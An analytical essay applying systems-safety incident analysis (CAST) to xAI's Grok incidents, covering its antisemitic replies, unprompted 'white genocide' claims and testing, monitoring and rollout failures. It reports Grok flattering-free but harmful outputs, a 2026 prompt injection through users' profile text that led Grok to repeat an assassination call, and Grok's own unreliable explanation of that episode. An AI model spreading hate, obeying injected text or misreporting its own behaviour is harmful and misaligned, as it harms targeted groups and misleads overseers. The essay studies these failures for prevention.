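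In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), senators and representatives from both parties asked which tests xAI completes before updates and whether it had followed a different process in May or July. They also asked whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released the update anyway. A CAST investigator would want the same answers, because releasing an update despite a warning is a different problem from running tests that showed no signs of antisemitism.

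Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that if a system prompt was responsible for the May incident, xAI had "deployed without sufficient testing". That seems right but incomplete, because whoever got the edit past the code review may well have got it past the tests too, in which case better tests would have made no difference.

### How many test replies are enough

If a share *p* of a bot's replies is bad after a change, the chance that *n* independent test replies are all fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one bad reply is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

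The failure rates in this example are invented. If half of all replies are bad, ten test replies will include a bad one 99.9% of the time. If one reply in a thousand is bad, a hundred test replies will include a bad one only about 10% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

A modest set of ordinary test questions would probably have exposed the May fault. Nobody has published the share of replies it affected, but it appeared in replies to questions about baseball, wrestling and television.

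The July fault was harder to test for because, according to xAI, the bot's behaviour depended on earlier posts in the thread. To continue the invented example, suppose one thread in 500 is hostile, and Grok writes a bad reply in half of those threads and in no others. One reply in a thousand is still bad overall, but the chance of finding the fault now depends mostly on which threads the testers choose.

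| Test set (invented numbers) | Share of bad replies in it | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 friendly threads | 0 | 0% |
| 100 threads chosen at random | 0.001 | About 10% |
| 3,000 threads chosen at random | 0.001 | About 95% |
| 10 hostile threads | 0.5 | 99.9% |

A few well-chosen threads are a better test than a large number of friendly ones. xAI's reference to a "distribution" of personas is therefore rather worrying. If its testers sampled personas in proportion to how common they are on X, hostile ones would have been a small part of the test. A persona also describes the person asking, whereas the trouble in July came partly from what other people had already posted in the thread. xAI may have tested for that too, but it didn't mention it.

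Testing Grok on hostile threads alone wouldn't be enough either, since it may have found the material for its Steinberg reply in posts elsewhere on X. A good test set would also include harmless questions for which a search of X returns vile posts.

If xAI kept the threads it simulated to confirm its July fix, it can run them again before every release at very little cost.

### Who noticed first, and how long correction took

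| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Change went live (Pacific time) | About 3:15 AM, 14 May | About 11 PM, 7 July |
| xAI noticed | Not disclosed | "Morning" of 8 July |
| Bad replies stopped | Probably 14 May, hour unknown | xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, 8 July |
| xAI explained the cause | Late on 15 May | Late on 11 July |

As far as the public record shows, users and journalists were the first to notice the problem in May. Platformer reported that the replies stopped "within a few hours", so someone at xAI must have learned of it fairly quickly, but the company has not said how.

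The July evidence leaves it unclear whether xAI's staff found the problem themselves or heard about it from others. xAI's later explanation said "we observed undesired responses", which suggests that staff found them. But its post on the day itself, quoted by Bloomberg Government, used the phrase "Since being made aware of the content", which sounds as though somebody told them. These accounts may both be true, since staff could have observed the problem by reading users' complaints on X. xAI also wrote that technical staff monitor the bot and that user feedback is "a significant help" to them.

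The 16 hours in July include both the time before xAI noticed the problem and the time it then took to stop the bot. xAI noticed in the "morning", which could mean any time between midnight and noon, so it took between one and 13 hours to notice and between three and 15 hours to act. If an employee saw the first bad reply at 8 AM, the bot ran for nine hours before anyone knew and for another seven afterwards. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time before xAI noticed.

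xAI said it eventually disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage". That suggests staff had been willing to leave it running while they looked for the cause, and changed their minds when more people started provoking it. Perhaps they had seen only a few bad replies and had no count of the rest. The lawmakers' letter claims that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A simple counter of unusual phrases could have picked that up, even if each reply looked ambiguous by itself.

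There had also been an earlier warning in Grok's replies about Jewish executives, which users had been sharing since the weekend, before the upstream update. Leveson describes a similar missed signal with the DC-10 airliner. Its manufacturer's studies had put the chance of losing engine power and damaging the wing slats on takeoff at less than one in a billion flights. This happened four times in the first few years without causing alarm, before it led to an accident. She thinks even one occurrence should have made someone doubt the estimate. By the same reasoning, the weekend's replies gave xAI grounds to doubt its understanding of the bot and hold off on further changes. It is unknown whether the engineer who released Monday's update had heard about them.

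xAI had another source of feedback available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, a blog post written the day after the July replies, noted that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong, while the private Grok chat had not. xAI later confirmed that no other service was affected. The two normally differ somewhat, but software that regularly put the same questions to both could have raised an alarm when they suddenly diverged, and pointed to the bot's own code as the likely source.

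### What became of the monitoring promise

In May, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to help it "respond faster if all other measures fail" (quoted by CNBC Africa). The other measures did fail in July, and the update went live at 11 PM, when a night shift would have been most useful.

Nobody outside xAI knows whether the round-the-clock monitoring team it promised in May existed by July. In its July explanation, the company referred only to "technical staff" and did not mention the promise. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. AI Lab Watch claims in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI has only a few safety staff, but this is a hostile critic's estimate, and the monitoring team might have belonged to a different department.

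If the team did exist, it didn't necessarily fail overnight. The worst known replies date from Tuesday, so there may have been little to see before morning. The hours between noticing the problem and shutting the bot down are harder to excuse, since the team's stated purpose was to respond faster. But its members may have been allowed only to report problems. Leveson writes that an unsafe change calls for alerting someone responsible for the safety constraints. An employee who can see the bot praising Hitler but has to find a manager before turning it off provides little protection.

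To judge the promise, an investigator would need the duty roster for the night of 7 July, the time of the first alert, and a record of who had authority to disable the bot. xAI has released none of these. It said afterwards that it had added "observability systems", meaning tools that show what running software is doing, so it presumably found the existing ones inadequate. A week later, when it acknowledged the two faults in Grok 4, it said it was "actively monitoring", according to Fortune (2025). It didn't say who was monitoring or whether they worked at night.

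Automated systems could block replies as well as raise alarms. A hate-speech filter, such as the one xAI apparently added on 8 July, can check every reply before Grok posts it, and it works whether the problem comes from the prompt, the surrounding code or the model. It can also provide feedback, because a sudden rise in blocked replies after a release strongly suggests that the release should be reversed.

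But the filter is also a measuring channel, and it can only stop what it can detect. The phrase "Every damn time", for example, contains no slur. Jewish Insider reported that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, urged AI companies that week to employ experts in extremist rhetoric and coded language. Such experts would have helped in July. In May, a hate-speech filter would probably have let many of the replies through, because they were restrained in tone and their main fault was raising a subject users hadn't asked about.

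### Releasing to one percent first

Nothing in xAI's account suggests that it released the July update in stages, which might have limited the harm. In another example with invented numbers, Grok writes 10,000 replies an hour, one in a thousand is harmful after an update, and the company takes 16 hours to stop the harmful replies. Grok would write 160 of them in that time if all traffic got the update, but only one or two if 1% did.

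This assumes that the company takes equally long to react in both cases. That is reasonable if the delay depends on the clock, for example because staff arrive at nine, but not if the company waits for complaints. If nobody notices until ten people have received a harmful reply, and this takes an hour with full exposure, it takes about 100 hours at 1%. Ten people have received harmful replies either way, so a staged rollout that relies on complaints may only postpone the harm.

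The company itself has to examine the replies in the small group, which is feasible because there are only 100 an hour. By the earlier formula, it needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand fault, so the first stage should last about 30 hours. With such a fault, the bot would write about three harmful replies during this wait, which engineers call a soak period.

How the company picks the 1% also matters for Grok. If software chose at random for each reply, a user asking follow-up questions would nearly always get the old version, so a fault that builds up over several replies would hardly ever appear. Assigning each whole thread to one version would avoid this.

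A small trial can show less abuse than a full release would attract. If only one thread in a hundred had used the new version, most of the people who baited the bot on 8 July would have failed to reproduce the trick and might have given up. That would have protected the public, but red-teaming has to look for the abuse that such a trial misses.

### How other companies test and release prompt changes

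Staged release is a long-established practice for ordinary software. Google lists progressive rollouts among the methods its reliability engineers use to keep failures rare. It now also uses STPA and CAST, and has published a CAST analysis of a Google Maps incident.

Companies seem to have been slower to apply the same care to prompts. In April 2026, Anthropic published an account of three faults in Claude Code, its programming assistant. One came from a system prompt instruction, added on 16 April to make the assistant less wordy, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

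Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that many employees were using different versions of the product from the public. Another of the three faults appeared only in stale sessions, so testing more fresh sessions would not have revealed it. The tests had to include stale sessions, just as tests in July had to include hostile threads.

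Anthropic promised to run a broader set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, have more staff use the public version, and add soak periods and gradual rollouts. It is too early to tell from the published accounts how well these measures work, but they are much more specific than the "pre-release processes" xAI said it had added in July 2025. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, recommends that level of detail as the industry standard.

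The same episode shows a drawback of staged rollouts. The three changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first had trouble telling the reports from normal variation. A company that runs several staged rollouts at once needs a record of which version produced each reply, or it won't know which change to reverse.

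### The cost of checking

These checks slow down a product that people use to ask about the day's news. A 30-hour soak period before every edit would be a serious burden, and the delay would sometimes do harm. While xAI was fixing Grok 4's tendency to call itself "MechaHitler", each extra day of testing would have exposed users to the old behaviour for another day.

The quick fix was incomplete. Willison recorded that xAI later had to add the words "even when asked" to its new instruction. A few test conversations with an insistent user might have exposed that gap on the first day.

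The company can also check changes more thoroughly when they affect more replies. It could test every change on a fixed set of a few hundred difficult threads, which software can run in minutes, and reserve long staged rollouts for changes that affect many replies. The exception would be restoring an earlier prompt that worked well, which would need neither step. Leveson takes a similar view of change in general, that people should be free to choose how they meet a safety constraint but not to break it.

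The person changing a prompt is a poor judge of how many replies the change will affect. Whoever made the May edit may have meant it only for questions about South Africa. It would be safer to run the old and new prompts on the same thousand recent posts and count how many replies differ substantially. Since a model can answer the same post differently each time, the company should also run the old prompt twice to see how much variation is normal.

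Such a comparison might have flagged the July update even if the sample contained no hostile threads. The old instructions also told Grok to leave out links and citations and to mention any related news, which would probably have changed its answers to friendly questions. An engineer who expected a routine code update to change nothing would have seen hundreds of different replies and had good reason to stop and find out why.

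## Why a single root cause is not enough

If an engineer had compared Grok's old and new replies on 7 July, noticed the obsolete instructions and cancelled the update, Grok probably wouldn't have praised Hitler the next day. But if nobody had asked why those instructions were still in the code, or why a routine update could send them to the model, a different change could still have caused similar trouble.

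xAI's July explanation leaves those questions open. It blames one update and three lines of text, which the company called the "main culprits" in the statement that Engadget reproduces. This is a root-cause explanation, in which the investigator follows the events back to a fault that somebody can fix and then stops. Leveson argues that the causes most worth removing usually lie further back.

### Three levels of cause

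In her 2026 article, Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The lowest is "what", the events that directly lead to the loss, such as an explosion. The middle level is "who and how", the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal. The highest is "why", the systemic factors that allowed those conditions to arise. Her examples include complacency, production pressure, failure to learn from earlier incidents and inadequate management of change.

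The events are usually unique to one accident. The conditions behind them may occur in several similar accidents, and the systemic factors can contribute to many different losses across a company or an industry. Removing a systemic factor therefore prevents the most losses, although its role is the hardest to prove from a single case.

| Level | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| What | Grok raised "white genocide" under unrelated posts | Grok posted antisemitic abuse and praised Hitler |
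| Who and how | Someone got an edit past code review (xAI's account) | An update revived obsolete instructions, and the model followed them (xAI's account) |
| Why | xAI has not said why anyone could bypass the review | xAI has not said why the instructions were still there, or why nobody foresaw that the update would revive them |

xAI's July repairs mostly belong to the middle row. The company said it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", meaning it reorganised the software. That removes those particular instructions, and a tidier system may make similar ones easier to spot. The measures it promised in May, tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, came closer to the bottom row, but xAI offered them without explaining why the existing review had been so easy to avoid.

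Sometimes no single fault explains an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. Grok may have had a similar problem on 8 July, when the public prompt and the old code could both have allowed it to offend.

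### The misnamed cities in Google Maps

Google has tried both kinds of investigation on the same incident. *CAST Analysis of a Google Maps Incident* (Barroso, 2025), a set of slides for a workshop at MIT, describes an import of city names from the US Census Bureau. The names were right in 44 states and wrong in six. Judging by a Reddit thread that Barroso cites, Maps was showing "Balance" next to some cities. The bureau uses that term for a merged city and county minus the smaller towns inside it, which it counts separately.

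The dataset passed Google's evaluation, and the company published it. Users then reported the odd names. Google quickly started an automatic rollback, but the rollback conflicted with corrections staff were making by hand.

Google's ordinary review found two root causes: inadequate evaluation tools and an imperfect sample of states. Its improvement plan addressed tools and evaluation but not the conflicting corrections, which the review had also noted.

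The CAST analysis covered what each group had believed. Program managers hadn't set strong policies for importing datasets, and they assumed the data had the same form in every state, in which case checking a few states would have been enough. Google had never imported a census dataset with city information, and earlier reviews had given the managers only cursory feedback about policies that staff weren't meeting. The managers saw good evaluation results and didn't know that the tool's default checks were wrong for this kind of data. The evaluators had no check for misnamed cities, so they also had no reason to worry. During the repair, responsibilities were unclear because the teams had changed over time.

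Barroso identified a changing environment as an underlying factor. The datasets had grown and the controls had not kept up, which weakened evaluation, tools and incident response together. The CAST improvement plan therefore also covered incident response.

Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations. However, he advocates the method, his slides don't measure whether its recommendations prevented later errors, and a second analysis can build on the first. CAST still added a useful finding, the mistaken belief that the data was uniform. Better sampling would catch the same error next time, but a manager who still assumed that new datasets were uniform could let a different error through.

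An investigator at xAI would look for a similar belief, for instance that an update to the code around the model needed no behavioural test. Given the cursory feedback at Google, the investigator would also ask whether xAI had used the two earlier incidents, in February and May, to learn how unwanted instructions reached the bot.

### Pressures above the engineers

Unwanted instructions reached the live bot three times in 2025. According to xAI, an employee added a line without asking in February, someone circumvented review in May, and an update revived old text in July. The events differed, as Leveson's scheme would lead one to expect if they shared a systemic cause. xAI may have closed each route after an incident without looking for others.

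The sequence of incidents makes it hard to accept each one as an isolated accident, but it doesn't prove that xAI's change process was flawed. xAI changed Grok's instructions often, and outsiders don't know how many edits went through proper review and did no harm. Three bad changes out of thirty would suggest a much worse process than three out of a thousand.

Musk's public demands are the best-documented pressure. Czopek describes programmers working under his direction to remove "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from Grok's replies. She also notes that Musk and Trump were promoting unfounded claims of "white genocide" around the time of the May incident. An engineer could have tried to please Musk without being told to, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

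Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that all models are aligned to "some set of ideals or preferences", so xAI isn't unusual in having a preferred direction. Safety depends on whether anyone turned Musk's preference into an instruction with limits. An engineer told to make Grok "less politically correct" knows which way to adjust it but not how far.

The launch of Grok 4 on 9 July is weaker evidence of pressure. xAI had planned the launch before the antisemitic replies and kept to its schedule, a day after disabling the bot and two days before publicly explaining what had gone wrong. Perhaps its engineers already knew the cause and were satisfied that the new model was unaffected. The schedule suggests that xAI was reluctant to delay a release, but not that anyone had rushed the upstream update to meet the date.

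In June 2026 Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued the company for wrongful dismissal. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder and Kim's supervisor, flouted those directives. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leadership.

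Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* quotes the complaint as alleging that Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one" and that Musk had to intervene. If true, this is an example of production pressure, but it is one side's account in a lawsuit, and neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had commented when the newspaper reported it. The complaint presents the "MechaHitler" episode as proof that Kim's warnings were right, but the quoted passage doesn't explain how the July update got through.

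Two other former employees described Musk differently in February 2026. Liberal.gr, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch's summary of an article in The Verge, reports that one considered safety a dead department at xAI. The other said Musk was actively trying to make the model less restrained because to him safety meant censorship. Former staff also complained that the company was stuck trying to catch up with competitors. These people are anonymous, their remarks come third-hand, and they spoke seven months after the July incident.

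Kim says the owner wanted safeguards and a deputy resisted them, while the anonymous source says the owner himself resisted them. Both could be partly right, since someone can demand testing in general and still push for a less restrained bot. xAI has no equivalent of the several safety culture assessments that Leveson draws on in her account of the Texas City refinery explosion, which all agreed that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

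### Were these change-management failures?

Anyone who calls both incidents change-management failures assumes that a change produced the replies, that a sound process would have stopped the change, and that the company didn't want the result.

The first claim has good support. The replies began and ended abruptly, and xAI says it traced the July behaviour to particular lines through experiments. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cites an NBC News finding that Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood before the update. Grok's reply about Jewish executives after the weekend edit contradicted that, though a comparison of single answers is only suggestive.

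A critic can reply, much as Ian Bicking did, that the model itself was too susceptible. Mahadevan told Czopek that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts, which contain plenty of misinformation and conspiracy theories. This training may well have mattered, and it may explain why the replies were so bad. But the update on the night of 7 July is still part of the explanation, because it may account for their timing. The model was presumably just as susceptible that afternoon, and the praise of Hitler came only after the update.

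The objection matters more for the remedy, because even if xAI controlled its prompts perfectly, a susceptible model could still react badly to something a user wrote or a search returned. But retraining a model is also a change. If xAI retrained Grok on the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk collected in June, it needed to assess that change before release. xAI hasn't said whether it retrained Grok on them.

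The second claim may be circular, because any process that let the change through can be called unsound afterwards. It is informative only if it specifies particular controls. A mandatory second approver would probably have stopped the May edit, and comparing complete prompts would probably have stopped the upstream update, but neither would have stopped the weekend edit.

One could also object that xAI had no effective process to fail. "Failure" suggests a procedure that normally works and broke down once. xAI said it had code review and standard tests, but it has published no record of either being used. If engineers routinely released edits without approval, nobody was really managing changes.

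Leveson's third level covers this case too, since a company manages change inadequately whether it lacks a procedure or ignores the one it has. But xAI could repair an existing procedure by closing one route around it, while creating a missing one would take staff, time and a leader willing to delay releases. xAI's May statement best fits the pattern at Moerdijk, where Shell had procedures that its staff didn't follow or use effectively.

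The third claim is the most vulnerable part of the argument. In February the edit protected Musk, in May the bot brought up a subject he had been promoting, and in July it had instructions not to fear offending the politically correct. Honest mistakes should sometimes embarrass the owner as well as his opponents. These three in a row followed Musk's opinions, so people understandably suspect that they weren't mistakes.

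A less sinister explanation is that the people changing Grok are mostly trying to move it in Musk's direction, so their mistakes would mostly be changes that went too far that way. xAI could have wanted the change and been horrified by the result. It is hard to believe that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, because it disabled the bot, apologised and faced trouble with foreign governments. It is far more plausible that xAI wanted the weekend edit's distrust of the media, since it restored much of that edit a week later.

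The label therefore fits the upstream update best. It also fits the May edit if xAI's account is true and the person responsible was acting against the company's wishes. It doesn't fit the weekend edit well, because the company probably got roughly the instruction it intended. An investigator would have to criticise the instruction itself and the people who chose it.

### Deliberate edits and the people in charge

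CAST investigators normally assume that the people involved were trying to do their jobs. This assumption fits the engineer who released the July update, but it fits the May edit less well because whoever made it may have wanted Grok to spread the claim. If so, asking why the edit made sense to that person would tell investigators little.

Leveson says that STPA treats intentional and unintentional causes alike. She doesn't say this of CAST, but an analyst using CAST can still borrow the idea and ask which control should have stopped the edit, whatever its motive. A bank, for example, can require two signatures on large transfers without knowing why a clerk might steal.

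Poor change management cannot explain the harm if the people at the top want the harmful behaviour. If an owner orders a politically slanted bot, staff could manage the change very well by reviewing the edit carefully, testing it and releasing it in stages. The public would still receive slanted answers, and the analyst would have to decide whether to count that as a loss even though the owner wanted it.

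In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) face a similar choice about whose losses to count when they apply safety engineering to a company's internal use of AI coding agents. They define losses from the developer's point of view, but treat society as a higher-level stakeholder with losses of its own. If Grok's answers were slanted, the harm would fall mainly on the public, and the control that failed would have to be somewhere above xAI, with regulators or perhaps with the advertisers and users who can leave X.

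Describing an incident as a change-management failure can also protect leaders, because it makes the incident sound like the release team's problem. In its own explanations, xAI blamed a recently hired employee, an unidentified person and some old code, and mentioned no manager's decision. But managers are controllers too, so a CAST analysis that covers only the engineers is incomplete. If nobody at xAI enforced review after February, the managers who could have done so are accountable for that, whether or not they approved of what Grok later wrote.

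The public record makes CAST hard to apply fairly. Outsiders know about the engineers from the company, and about the leaders largely from Musk's posts and from former staff who left unhappy. An analysis based on these sources will be fairly detailed near the bottom of the control structure and vague at the top. The analyst has to leave the top blank, because missing evidence doesn't show whether Musk was at fault.

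### Grok after July 2025

Two later incidents are relevant to whether xAI's controls improved, although no reported prompt edit caused either. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people at X users' request, showing some of them undressed, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

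Users requested these images, so the case differs from the replies about South Africa. But letting a public bot edit photographs is a major change, and sexual abuse is an obvious hazard to check for before release. Either xAI did not assess that hazard adequately, or it did and the safeguards were far too weak.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, was supposed to provide outside control, but Vergnolle reports that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. According to Leveson, Shell at least had the right documents at Moerdijk, but inspectors mainly confirmed this and didn't notice, or didn't act on, its departures from its own safety system. The European Commission was still investigating the images in early December 2026, so its findings can't yet show whether xAI's controls have improved.

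In August 2026, users wrote false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the text. Grok repeated it publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. The profile text had become part of the effective prompt without anyone at xAI changing a file.

A filter like the one xAI announced in July 2025 should also catch a plain call to kill a named person, but evidently nothing caught this one. The response may have been quicker than in 2025, since the posts soon disappeared and X banned some of the accounts. IBTimes UK writes that xAI introduced 24-hour monitoring after the earlier incidents, but it may only be repeating xAI's promise of May 2025.

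xAI issued no formal statement about the August replies. The only explanation, a "prompt-injection glitch", came from Grok, whose accounts of its own behaviour were unreliable in 2025. On that occasion the public learned less from the company than it had after either of the 2025 incidents.

### What xAI would have to disclose

Carlucci and colleagues have a useful way of dealing with gaps in the public record. They first work out from published documents who controls what at a typical AI company. They mark a controller as absent, rather than guessing, if the documents name nobody for a task. They then check each requirement against other evidence and judge it evidenced, violated or unknown. Every "unknown" becomes something the company would have to disclose.

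They found, for example, that the documents named an executive who could approve a model's internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could pause or restrict its use. They caution that a company may have such a person without disclosing it. Their study examined a generic developer using methods other than CAST, so it isn't evidence about xAI. The table applies their three verdicts to Grok, and another analyst might well choose different requirements.

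| Requirement | Verdict | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves every prompt change | Violated in May, on xAI's account; unknown since | Text of the May edit, the route it took, and a log matching later releases to approvals |
| Someone approves the complete text the model receives | Unknown | The July update, its reviewers, and whose job this was |
| Tests cover every change that affects replies | Unknown | Test records for the weekend edit and the upstream update |
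| Someone on duty can switch the bot off | Unknown | The duty roster for 7 and 8 July, the time of the first alert, and staff instructions |
| Leaders' requests go through ordinary review | Unknown | Messages from Musk and managers about Grok's answers, and a record of any overrides |
| Training changes receive the same scrutiny | Unknown | What xAI changed before Musk's announcement of 4 July |
| The company learns from incidents | Unknown, though the repetition counts against it | Internal reports on February and May, and what xAI changed afterwards |

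Records from 2025 wouldn't show whether the controls work now. Carlucci and colleagues point out that safeguards can decay through ordinary use, as when exceptions accumulate or a company upgrades a model without updating its system prompt. They want regular figures, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention. For Grok, the most useful figure might be how many prompt changes went live each quarter without prior approval.

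xAI would have good reasons not to publish everything. A description of how someone bypassed the review could help the next person do it, and the logs contain users' conversations. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor under confidentiality. The text of the May edit raises neither problem, unless the wording itself reveals something about xAI's security.

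xAI hasn't said whether it preserved its logs from May and July 2025. If it deleted them, nobody can now recover the exact text that Grok received. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for stored inputs and outputs.

Logs also don't record what the engineers believed, so a CAST investigator would need to interview them. That is becoming harder, because Ba left xAI in February 2026, and Liberal.gr reports that at least 11 engineers and two cofounders announced their departures in one week that month.
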